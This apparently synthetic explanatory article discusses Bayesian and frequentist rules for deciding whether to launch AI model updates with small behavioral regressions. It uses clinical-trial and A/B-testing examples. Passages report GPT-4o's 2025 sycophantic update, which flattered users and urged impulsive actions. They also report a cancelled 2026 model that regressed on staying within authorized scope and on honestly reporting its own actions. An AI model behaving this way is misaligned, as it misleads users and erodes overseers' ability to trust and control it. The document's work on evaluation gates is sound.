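# Bayesian decision rules for accepting small behavioral regressions in AI updates

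## The launch decision and the significance test that usually guards it

Bayesian decision rules for AI updates are used to decide whether to replace a deployed AI model with a newer version that may behave slightly worse in some respects. The developer estimates a probability distribution over how much worse the newer version really is, then launches or blocks it based on that distribution or the expected loss it implies. The usual alternative is a significance test against a fixed limit. Most of what statisticians know about either approach comes from clinical trials, online experiments and simulations, and few tests on language model launches have been published.

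### What an update changes

An update to a language model usually means a new round of post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one update.

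All the signals act on the same model, so a change meant to improve one behavior can easily disturb another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report published alongside the model, reports both improvements and regressions relative to the previous model. On deliberately hard prompts, the share of acceptable responses rose from 83.2% to 92.1% for nonviolent illicit behavior but fell from 92.6% to 86.6% for sexual content. In a test of health conversations, the new model scored 4.4 points higher on asking for missing information and 10.1 points lower on emergency triage.

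A launch gate is the set of checks run on an updated model before release, together with the rule for deciding from the results whether to release it. In early 2025, OpenAI's gate consisted of automated evaluations on fixed datasets, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations, and a small A/B test. In the A/B test, a few users got the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.

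### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Early usage had made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

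In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had said that its behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

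The case was partly a failure to weigh evidence properly. But OpenAI had no evaluation in its deployment process that tracked sycophancy, so no decision rule, Bayesian or not, could have caught the problem from the existing metrics. The A/B results may even have made the update look better, since people often enjoy agreement.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even where it had only proxy measures or qualitative signals. In September 2026 it canceled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company's safety head said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of staying within authorized scope and of reporting its own actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1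 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the same model was expected to be a major improvement at working without human help. So behavior can now stop a launch, at least when the regression is serious. Small regressions are harder to judge, because almost any update will show a few.

### Three rules for the same data

The incumbent is the model now deployed, and the candidate is the updated model that might replace it. A behavior rate is the share of responses showing an unwanted behavior, such as sycophancy. The regression is the candidate's behavior rate minus the incumbent's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the candidate is worse. The tolerance is the largest regression the developer has decided in advance to accept.

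An evaluation gives only a noisy estimate of the true regression, so a gate can make two kinds of error. A false pass launches an update whose true regression exceeds the tolerance. A false block stops an update whose true regression is within the tolerance, and users then keep a model that may be worse in every other respect. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter rule produces fewer false passes but more false blocks.

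Write d for the observed regression, s for its standard error (the typical size of the noise in d) and t for the tolerance. The number 1.645 sets a one-sided 95% confidence bound. Three rules are then available:

- The point-estimate rule launches if d ≤ t. It ignores the noise.
- The no-detected-harm rule launches if d − 1.645s ≤ t. It blocks only when the data show convincingly that the regression is too large.
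- The non-inferiority rule launches if d + 1.645s ≤ t. It passes the candidate only when the data rule out a regression larger than the tolerance, at a 5% error rate. In this setting statisticians call the tolerance the margin.

The last two formulas differ by one sign, which reverses the burden of proof. Under the no-detected-harm rule, a noisy evaluation helps the candidate, and a developer who tested almost nothing would launch almost everything. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example with a true regression of 20 points, a tolerance of 5 and a standard error of 10. The no-detected-harm rule launches this candidate about 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule launches it less than 0.1% of the time.

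Their main simulation models a developer checking many things at once. They divided an evaluation into 1, 8 or 32 slices, such as tasks, languages or customer groups, and drew 512 paired comparisons of the candidate and incumbent for each. In the harmful scenario, the candidate was truly 2.2 points worse on one slice, against a tolerance of 2 points, and 8 points better on all the others, so every launch was a false pass. They ran 20,000 trials and used the same draws for every rule.

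| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more slices because of the correction for multiple tests, which is good practice elsewhere. Someone who runs 32 tests for harm expects a few false alarms, so the correction requires stronger evidence from each test. Here that makes real harm easier to miss. The non-inferiority gate needs no such correction because the candidate has to pass on every slice. A harmful candidate can pass only if its results look acceptable by chance on the slice where it is harmful.

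The 99.7% figure needs context because the harmful slice was only 0.2 points past the tolerance, and no test with 512 comparisons can reliably detect a gap that small. A false pass of that size also does little more harm than a regression the developer had already agreed to accept. The example with the 20-point regression is in some ways more worrying.

The non-inferiority gate can block good updates. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was one point better than the incumbent on every slice and found that it passed less often as the number of slices grew. A normal approximation to their design puts the chance of passing at about 96% for one slice and about 24% for 32 independent slices. In a separate experiment with small networks that read handwritten digits, the gate blocked every proposed update, including ones with higher average accuracy than the incumbent. Each digit had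 only 35 to 37 test images. With so few, the conservative bound they used allows for an error of about 41 points, so no realistic candidate could have met the 3-point tolerance.

This evidence all comes from synthetic numbers and digit classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues state that it doesn't establish benefits for language model upgrades. The guarantee also covers only a single candidate chosen before the test. It fails if a developer tries many candidates on the same data and launches whichever one passes.

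### What OpenAI's system cards report

The wording of OpenAI's system cards comes closest to the no-detected-harm rule with a tolerance of zero. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor using McNemar's test, which uses the prompts where exactly one model fails. It describes the models as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" on every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual material.

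In hate, one of the comparable categories, the share of acceptable responses fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, so the share of unacceptable responses rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. A change that large can be nonsignificant in McNemar's test at the usual 5% level only if the evaluation has fewer than roughly 200 prompts. The lack of significance therefore mostly reflects the small number of prompts, and is weak evidence that the two models behave alike.

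Other cards from 2026 use similar phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant card describes regressions on graphic violence and violent illicit behavior as having "low statistical significance". Its GPT-5.5 card reports that most regressions were not statistically significant, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same of a regression on hateful image inputs.

These phrases describe results, and OpenAI may well base launch decisions on other evidence too. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it also reviewed online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. A significant regression did not automatically stop that launch either. Acceptable responses fell from 86.7% to 70.3% on gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content, and OpenAI launched the model with an extra filter for graphic erotic content and tighter protections for users it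 believed to be under 18. The test prompts are deliberately difficult, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

### A running example

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare, and the same numbers will serve throughout. A developer collects 2,000 responses from the incumbent and finds that 160 are sycophantic, a behavior rate of 8%. It collects another 2,000 from the candidate and finds 180, or 9%. The observed regression is 1.0 point. If the two samples are independent, its standard error is

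√(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088,

or 0.88 points. The developer has set a tolerance of 2 points.

The point-estimate rule allows the launch because the estimated regression of 1.0 points is below the tolerance of 2. The no-detected-harm rule also allows it, because the lower bound is 1.0 − 1.45 = −0.45, well below the tolerance. The non-inferiority test blocks the launch because the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.0 + 1.45 = 2.45 points, so the data don't rule out a regression larger than 2.

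The estimate lies exactly halfway between no regression and the largest acceptable one, so testing the same 4,000 responses for any worsening or for non-inferiority gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.13. An analyst who tested for any worsening could write "not statistically significant" in a system card, while one who tested for non-inferiority would have to write that the candidate had failed.

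Whether blocking is a mistake here depends on the true regression, which nobody knows. If it is 1.0 point, the candidate is acceptable by the developer's own standard, but a non-inferiority test with this much data would still block it about 70% of the time. More data would help. If the observed rates held steady, about 4,200 responses from each model would bring the upper bound down to 2 points. Running both models on the same prompts usually helps too, because some of the noise cancels out.

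Collecting more data is cheap for short chat responses, but it may not be for agents that carry out long tasks. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a complex run of a frontier agent costs $5 to $15, so 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. Developers who can't afford more data have to decide with the data they have, and choosing a 5% error rate then implies a judgment about how much worse a false pass is than a false block.

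### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The 5% in a non-inferiority test is roughly how often the procedure would wrongly pass a candidate whose true regression was right at the tolerance. It is easily misread as the chance that a candidate which passed is unacceptable. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading their own guarantee that way, since it does not give a probability about the particular model being tested or guarantee anything about the updates that are launched.

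To get a probability about the model in hand, one needs Bayes' rule, which has three ingredients. The prior is a probability distribution over the true regression before anyone looks at the evaluation data. A developer whose earlier updates all moved sycophancy by less than a point would give very little prior probability to a jump of 4 points. The likelihood measures how well each possible true regression accounts for the data. In the running example, the observed counts are about half as probable if the true regression is 2 points as they are if it is 1 point, and about 0.3% as probable if it is 4 points. The posterior is the updated distribution, which comes from multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every possible value and rescaling so that the total is 1:

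posterior ∝ prior × likelihood.

When data is scarce, the prior matters a lot, and two careful teams could look at the same evaluation and disagree about the launch. Their conclusions converge as they collect more data, because the likelihood comes to dominate. Critics of Bayesian methods see this dependence on the prior as a serious defect. Defenders reply that a developer's record of past updates contains useful information, which is lost if the test leaves it out.

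### Published Bayesian gates

At least one company, though not a frontier AI developer, has published a Bayesian launch rule that it uses in practice. Protom, an IT consultancy in Naples, assesses systems that answer questions from a client's documents. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes Protom's gate, which computes the posterior probability that a new version's pass rate is more than 3 points below the old one's. If that probability is 80% or more, the gate blocks the launch. From 50% up to 80%, it sends the case to a human reviewer, and below 50% it recommends launch, provided no other check has failed. The default prior treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a deliberate choice to keep evidence from earlier versions out of the verdict.

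In simulations with 20 to 200 test cases and a candidate truly 5 points worse, a simple point-estimate gate launched the candidate 29% to 42% of the time. The Bayesian gate at its default settings did no better, launching it 30% to 44% of the time. Its prior is so flat that the posterior probability of a regression above 3 points drops below 50% roughly when the observed regression drops below 3 points, so the two gates are nearly the same rule. The Bayesian formula therefore added little protection by itself. A stricter threshold, with human review starting at 40%, reduced the launch rate to 22% to 35%, but it also sent more harmless updates to review.

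Zeloni and colleagues also tested the AI judges that produce such scores. On 1,200 answers, a cheap judge model was barely better than chance at telling supported answers from unsupported ones, although its output was always well-formed. A team whose launch gate relied on that judge would be in much the same position as OpenAI in April 2025.

Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, includes a Bayesian option in a testing framework for AI agents. It uses the posterior probability of a regression to reach a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Among the large developers, OpenAI judges safety regressions by statistical significance in its cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft may have published different kinds of rules.

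## Gating on the probability that a regression exceeds the tolerance

The simplest Bayesian gate depends on one number, the exceedance probability, which is the posterior probability that the true regression is larger than the tolerance t. The developer chooses a threshold q before the evaluation and launches the candidate if

P(true regression > t | data) < q.

With q = 0.05, a candidate launches only if the developer ends up more than 95% sure that its regression is tolerable. Until someone assigns losses to false passes and false blocks, 0.05 is just a convention borrowed from significance testing.

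### Computing the exceedance probability

In the running example, 160 of the incumbent's 2,000 responses and 180 of the candidate's were sycophantic. Suppose the developer starts with a flat prior, under which every behavior rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1, 1), one member of a family of distributions over proportions. The family is convenient because updating it only takes addition. After x unwanted responses out of n, the posterior is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), which gives:

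- incumbent: Beta(161, 1841), with a mean of 8.04% and a standard deviation of 0.61 points
- candidate: Beta(181, 1821), with a mean of 9.04% and a standard deviation of 0.64 points

The most direct way to estimate this probability is by simulation. A computer draws one rate from each posterior, subtracts the incumbent's from the candidate's, repeats this many times and counts how often the difference is above 2 points. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives a few lines of Python that compare two models this way with 2,000 draws. With that many draws, the estimate here has a random error of about 0.7 percentage points, so an estimate close to q needs more draws.

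A normal approximation avoids the simulation. The difference between the two rates has a mean of 1.00 points and a standard deviation of √(0.61² + 0.64²) ≈ 0.88 points. The tolerance of 2 points is therefore 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, and 12.8% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The exact Beta calculation gives nearly the same answer. Since 12.8% is more than 5%, the gate blocks the launch.

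With small counts, the choice of formula matters more. Suppose each model answers 50 prompts and neither shows the behavior. The ordinary standard-error formula, which plugs in the observed rates, then gives a standard error of zero, so the candidate passes with apparent certainty. Under the Beta posteriors, the probability of a regression above 2 points is about 18%. Bowyer and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by simulating evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the ordinary formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, as did the Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927.

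In the main simulations, the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution they used as the prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average and so somewhat favors the Bayesian intervals. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the ordinary ones.

### When both models answer the same prompts

The calculation so far treats the two sets of responses as independent. If both models answered the same 2,000 prompts, only the prompts on which they differ carry information about the regression. Suppose both models were sycophantic on 120 prompts, the candidate alone on 60 and the incumbent alone on 40. The totals are still 180 and 160, but the standard error is now

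√((0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01²) / 2,000) ≈ 0.0050,

or 0.50 points instead of 0.88. The tolerance is then two standard deviations above the estimate, the exceedance probability falls to 2.3%, and the candidate launches. All of this gain comes from the overlap. If the two models had been sycophantic together on only about 14 prompts, as chance alone would produce, pairing would have gained nothing.

Pairing can also save labeling work. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) scores a prompt +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the change in accuracy. If both versions give the same final answer, the score must be 0, so no human has to check the answers. This helps with math problems but would probably help less with sycophancy, where two free-form responses rarely match.

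Zeloni and colleagues' gate treats the two runs as independent even when they share test cases. They defend this as conservative because it overstates the uncertainty and so should push doubtful updates toward human review or blocking. That holds only for thresholds below 50%, because a wider posterior moves probabilities toward 50% but not past it. Their default settings start review at 50% and blocking at 80%, so the approximation can turn a block into a review but can't send to review an update that would otherwise have launched.

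### Why a flat prior gives back the significance test

The earlier non-inferiority test on these data had a p-value of about 0.13, which matches the exceedance probability of 0.128. Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, explain why the two match when the tolerance is zero, and the same argument holds for a tolerance of t.

Take a flat prior on the regression itself. The posterior is then a bell curve centered on the observed regression d, with standard deviation s. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x,

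exceedance probability = 1 − Φ((t − d)/s).

The p-value comes from a different bell curve. It assumes that the true regression is exactly t and measures how often chance would then produce an observed regression of d or lower:

p-value = Φ((d − t)/s).

The two curves have the same width and their centers are the same distance apart, so the two areas are equal. The equality is exact for normal data with a known standard error and approximate for two rates. Shi and Yin checked the approximation on random results with 20, 50, 100 and 500 patients per group and found small differences that shrank as the groups grew.

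A flat-prior gate with q = 0.05 is therefore equivalent to the non-inferiority test. Setting q to 0.5 gives the point-estimate rule, and 0.95 gives the no-detected-harm rule.

Shi and Yin see this as a point in favor of p-values, which critics often fault for not being the probability of any hypothesis. They argue that the p-value has a simple Bayesian interpretation in one-sided tests. But that interpretation assumes flat priors on the two behavior rates. Before any data are seen, those priors imply a 40% chance that the candidate is more than 10 points worse than the incumbent, which no developer believes about a routine update. Someone who reads 0.128 as the real chance of an unacceptable regression has accepted those priors, perhaps without noticing. A prior built from past updates could give a quite different number.

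### One posterior, several tolerances

Even with a flat prior, the posterior is useful for more than a verdict at one tolerance. In the running example, with independent samples, it gives:

| Tolerance (points) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | 87% | 50% | 29% | 13% | 4.5% | 1.2% |

A product manager who would accept 3 points and a safety lead who would accept 1 can both use this table, and they can see that they disagree about tolerances rather than data. *Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials* (Turner, Clements and colleagues, 2023) plots the same information as a curve. Frequentists can draw an equivalent curve from confidence levels, but they rarely do so in clinical trials.

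The table also makes cheating easy. The candidate fails at a tolerance of 2 points and passes at 2.5, so a team that wants to launch has an obvious incentive to choose 2.5 after seeing the results. The developer still has to fix the tolerance, or the set of tolerances, in advance.

The same posterior can be converted to other scales. In *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales*, Azzolina, Bressan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a trial of two kinds of breathing support for infants with bronchiolitis. They found a 90% probability that the newer method led to fewer intubations and a 99% probability that any increase was within the trial's tolerance of 15 percentage points. But 29% of infants on the standard method needed intubation, so a 15-point rise, to 44%, would have nearly doubled the odds of intubation. If the standard rate had been 10%, the same rise would have tripled the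 odds.

Language model behaviors vary even more in how common they are. In the running example, a tolerance of 2 points lets sycophancy rise by a quarter, from 8% to 10%. For a behavior seen in 0.5% of responses, the same tolerance would allow a fivefold increase.

### When experts disagree about the tolerance

All of this assumes the tolerance is known, but often nobody knows what it should be. Aupiais, Alberti and colleagues (2019) treated it as uncertain too in *A Bayesian non-inferiority approach using experts' margin elicitation*. While helping to monitor a French trial of a halved steroid dose for women at risk of premature delivery, they sent a questionnaire to 78 of its investigators, and 44 replied. For each of four complications in newborns, including death, they gave the expected rate under the full dose and asked for the highest rate the doctor would tolerate under the half dose.

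The researchers fitted a distribution to the answers and kept the disagreement in it instead of averaging it away. If f(x) is the density of experts whose tolerance is x, the exceedance probability becomes

∫ P(true regression > x | data) f(x) dx.

This means computing the exceedance probability at each tolerance and averaging the results, weighted by how many experts hold each view. Suppose a third of the developer's reviewers in the running example would accept 1 point, a third 2 points and a third 3 points. The average of 50%, 12.8% and 1.2% is about 21%, well above the 12.8% for a fixed tolerance of 2, because the strict reviewers raise the average by more than the lenient ones lower it.

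Uncertainty about the tolerance doesn't always change the result much. When planning a trial of HIV treatment in children, Turner and colleagues replaced a fixed tolerance of 10 points with a range from 5 to 15. The chance of a successful trial rose almost in a straight line with the tolerance, so the effects of stricter and more lenient tolerances nearly canceled out, and the overall chance fell only from 83% to 78%.

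A more awkward problem in the French survey was that most of the experts answered zero. With a tolerance of zero and a flat prior, a candidate identical to the incumbent has an average exceedance probability of 50%, however large the evaluation. If half of a developer's reviewers answered zero, the probability averaged across reviewers would be at least 25% for an unchanged candidate in a typical evaluation, so the candidate would rarely pass a 5% gate.

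Aupiais and colleagues could accept this because their gate worked in the opposite direction. By the end of the trial, they declared an excess of a complication unacceptable only if the probability reached 60% to 82%, depending on the complication. They chose those thresholds by simulation to keep false alarms at or below 10%. For future trials, they suggest reminding experts that zero isn't a possible answer. AI developers may need the same reminder, since few people will want to put in writing how much extra sycophancy is acceptable.

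### A verdict of "collect more data"

With two thresholds, a gate can return a third verdict. The developer might launch if the probability is below 5%, block if it is above 50%, and collect more data in between. The running example, at 12.8%, would call for more data, which seems a fairer reading of the evidence than outright rejection. Bhardwaj defends the "inconclusive" verdict, arguing that neither "pass" nor "fail" is an honest answer when there are too few runs to separate signal from noise.

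A confidence interval that includes the tolerance also puts an update in the middle zone, so this verdict doesn't require Bayesian statistics. Bhardwaj's framework mainly uses intervals. The developer's response to a middle-zone result probably matters more than how the gate computes it. A human reviewer, as in the gate from Zeloni and colleagues, can add judgment but can't enlarge the sample. That gate also has a separate "not evaluable" verdict, so missing data or a malformed score from an AI judge never counts as a pass. If the developer collects more data, the gate has to deal with repeated looks at the same comparison, which statisticians have argued about for decades.

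### How much evidence the TREAT trial asked for

Sometimes researchers cannot collect enough data for a conventional test. *A Bayesian framework to evaluate non-inferiority in randomized controlled trials* (Cornelius, Elkes and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in the planning of TREAT, a trial to test whether a newer drug, mepolizumab, was acceptably close to the established omalizumab in children with severe asthma. The researchers expected about 2.5 asthma attacks per child per year and set a tolerance of 0.5 extra attacks. A conventional non-inferiority test with a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of passing an equally good drug would have needed around 600 children. The researchers thought they could recruit about 150 in three to four years and get full results from 130.

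To work out what 130 results could show, they simulated 1,000 trials for each combination of three true effects and four priors, and averaged the posterior probability that the newer drug was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than the tolerance.

| True effect of the newer drug | Vague prior | Three informative priors |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of attacks | 0.88 | 0.87–0.91 |
| One fewer attack a year | >0.99 | >0.99 |
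| One more attack a year | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With results from only 98 children, the average for the worse drug rose to as much as 0.22. When the simulated attacks varied more from child to child, the averages with all 130 children were less reassuring, at 0.71 to 0.83 for an equal drug and 0.30 to 0.44 for a worse one.

The Bayesian analysis needed 150 children instead of 600 almost entirely because it accepts weaker evidence. The prior can't explain the reduction, since the vague prior alone gives 0.88 and the informative priors barely change that figure.

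A short calculation shows this. Let k be the tolerance divided by the standard error. If the two drugs are truly equal and the prior is flat, then

average posterior probability of non-inferiority = Φ(k/√2)

chance of passing the conventional test = Φ(k − 1.96).

With 130 children, k is about 1.64 (measured on the logarithm of the attack rate, as in the trial's model). The first formula gives 0.88, the same as the simulation. The second gives 38%, so an equally good drug would fail the conventional test about six times in ten, even though the trial looks reassuring by the Bayesian measure. The conventional test would need an error rate of about 36%, instead of 2.5%, to give that drug a 90% chance of passing with so few children.

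When the target is 90% on both measures, the conventional test needs about 3.2 times as much data, and this difference doesn't depend on prior information. Turner and colleagues found a similar gap in the HIV trial, where 110 patients per group gave an average posterior probability of 90% and a conventional test needed 310. With a flat prior, they needed 440 patients per group to get a posterior probability above 97.5% in 90% of trials, which is roughly the conventional standard. This is more than 310 because their calculation also allowed for uncertainty about the true failure rates. They advise against choosing the average-probability approach just to get a smaller sample.

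The TREAT results also benefit from the choice of scenarios, because the worse drug in the simulations caused one extra attack a year, twice the tolerance. A drug right at the tolerance would get an average probability of about 50%, and one slightly beyond it would get a probability close to that. The simulations leave out these small unacceptable regressions, which are the hardest for a gate to detect.

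TREAT is still a defensible trial, because Cornelius and colleagues state that their probabilities aren't comparable with a conventional error rate, and the realistic alternative was no trial. A developer testing expensive agents may be in a similar position, but one testing chat responses usually isn't, and should be suspicious of a Bayesian plan that seems to need only a quarter of the data.

The same gap exists in the running example. Suppose the candidate's true sycophancy rate is 8%, the same as the incumbent's. With 2,000 responses from each model, the posterior probability that the candidate's regression is tolerable averages about 95%. A flat-prior gate with q = 0.05 would still block the candidate about one time in four, because that probability varies between evaluations and a launch depends on only one.

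### Bayesian evaluation of language models

Most published Bayesian work on language models measures one model or ranks several, but does not extend to launch decisions. It does account for random variation in how well a model answers the same prompt from one run to the next, which the running example leaves out.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt many times and gave each its own Beta posterior. On 27 web-search questions from the GAIA benchmark, a small OpenAI model answered 17 correctly (63%) in a single run. Over repeated runs the average was about 54%, and only about six questions had a success rate above 90%. The researchers conclude that a single run overstates reliability. The drop from 63% to 54% is the fairer measure of this. Comparing 17 with six exaggerates the problem, because a question with a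 60% success rate falls well short of 90% but will still usually pass a single run.

Their other results matter more for a launch gate because they show that an average can hide large differences between prompts. On a set of 80 general prompts, judges preferred two models about equally often overall, but one model reliably won on 23 prompts and the other on about 20. GPT-4o mini refused most of a set of 100 harmful requests nearly every time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. A gate on the average regression would miss an update that left the overall behavior rate unchanged but made behavior much worse on a few kinds of prompt.

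Kher and colleagues also used the posteriors to decide which prompt to run next, choosing the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than running every prompt equally often, and on the general prompts it took less than half as many. The reduction was small on the harmful requests, where nearly all the prompts behaved alike. In a simulated comparison of two systems with very few runs allowed, the method identified the better one 84% of the time, against 73% for equal allocation.

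These posteriors describe only the prompts in the benchmark. Running 100 prompts 20 times each produces 2,000 responses, but they are weaker evidence of what users will see than responses to 2,000 different prompts would be. A gate that treats the two as equivalent will underestimate the uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found a related problem when several questions shared one passage of text. On small tests, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage.

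Improvements attributed to Bayesian methods can also have a simpler cause. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) ranks models by the posterior mean of their success rates. These rankings settled faster than rankings by Pass@k, a common score that counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. But the paper also proves that, with a flat prior, its ranking is identical to ranking by average accuracy. The improvement therefore comes from using averages instead of Pass@k, and the posterior adds a measure of uncertainty.

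The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) placed five models on a scale defined by six OpenAI models. With 20 questions, each model's most likely position had a probability of at least 65%. With 10 or fewer, it fell below 50%. But the six reference models ranged from 14% to 82% correct, so neighboring ones were about 14 percentage points apart on average.

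Detecting a regression of a point or two takes far more data. In a simulation by Hariri and colleagues, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. Telling them apart with 95% confidence took about 199 runs of each question per model, or nearly 12,000 runs in total. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run costs $5 to $15, so that many runs would cost about $60,000 to $180,000.

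## Priors built from past updates

A developer that has updated its model before can estimate a prior from the results of those updates instead of starting from a flat one. If earlier updates mostly moved sycophancy by a point or less, the next one probably will too. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, and companies that run many A/B tests use it widely. Most of the evidence for it comes from those tests rather than from language model launches.

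### From a record to a prior

Suppose the developer in the running example tested each past update the same way, so every observed regression has a standard error of about 0.88 points. The observed regressions average zero, with a standard deviation of 1.33 points. Some of that spread is evaluation noise, so a prior with a standard deviation of 1.33 points would be too wide.

Guo, McQueen and Richardson (2020), in *Empirical Bayes for Large-Scale Randomized Experiments*, treat each observed effect as the true effect plus independent noise. Variances of independent quantities add, so

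observed variance = variance of the true regressions + noise variance.

Here the variance of the true regressions is 1.33² − 0.88² ≈ 1.0. The prior is then a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 point. If the past evaluations differed in size, a computer can fit the mean and variance using a separate noise level for each result.

The prior can have a nonzero mean. *SAGE* (2026), one of the few examples involving language models, describes a system that searches for better prompts and compares them in live A/B tests. A normal prior fitted to all the candidate prompts had a mean improvement of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%. The system needed a prior because chaining together the observed gains of each round's winner gave a total of 29.4%, which was too high because each winner was chosen partly for lucky noise. Retraining a model may produce a different spread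 of effects than changing its prompt.

A normal distribution may also have the wrong shape. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) describes a common alternative in online experiments, which assumes that some fraction of past changes had no effect and that the effects of the rest followed a normal distribution. An effect of exactly zero is less plausible for a retrained model than for a reworded button, so a developer might replace the "no change" part with a very narrow normal distribution around zero.

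Hariri and colleagues suggest using an older model's results as the prior for its successor. In simulated updates of eight models, this gave more accurate rankings from a few trials, but it is riskier for a launch gate. In the running example, it would mean adding the incumbent's 2,000 responses to the candidate's. The estimated regression would then fall from 1.0 point to about 0.5, only because of the assumption that the candidate behaves like the incumbent.

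### What the prior does to the running example

Write θ for the true regression, and m and τ for the mean and standard deviation of the prior. As before, d is the observed regression and s its standard error. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

posterior ∝ exp(−(θ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(d − θ)²/2s²).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the sum of two quadratics in θ is another quadratic, so the posterior is also normal. Completing the square gives

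posterior mean = wd + (1 − w)m

posterior variance = ws²

with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the new data. A noisy evaluation gets little weight, so the estimate moves toward the prior mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

With a prior standard deviation of 1 point, w is 1/(1 + 0.77) ≈ 0.56. The posterior mean is 0.56 points and the posterior standard deviation is 0.66 points. The 2-point tolerance is 2.17 standard deviations above the mean, so the exceedance probability is 1.5%, compared with 12.8% under the flat prior. At q = 0.05, the rule now launches the candidate, which it blocked under the flat prior using the same 4,000 responses.

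With a prior standard deviation of 3 points, w is 0.92 and the exceedance probability is 10%, so the candidate is still blocked. The decision changes at a prior standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The launch decision therefore depends on how much past updates varied, which the developer may know only roughly.

The best argument for using the record of past updates is Guo and colleagues' proof that posterior probabilities are calibrated if the prior matches the real distribution of effects. Calibrated here means that among all updates with an exceedance probability of 10%, exactly 10% exceed the tolerance. P-values are not guaranteed to be calibrated in this way. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, adds that frequentists also rely on earlier results when they choose a sample size, but leave those assumptions out of the final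 calculation, where critics could examine them.

The prior's contribution can also be measured in responses. In the running example, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 point adds as much information as 1,550 extra responses from each model, and one with a standard deviation of 3 points adds as much as about 170. A developer testing chat responses can collect the extra data and avoid arguing about priors. For complex agents, the same information would cost about $15,000 to $46,000 by Bhardwaj's estimate, which makes using the record of past updates much more attractive.

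### An update that passes without a test

Under the narrower prior, the probability of a regression of more than 2 points is 2.3% before any testing. That is below 5%, so an untested update would pass.

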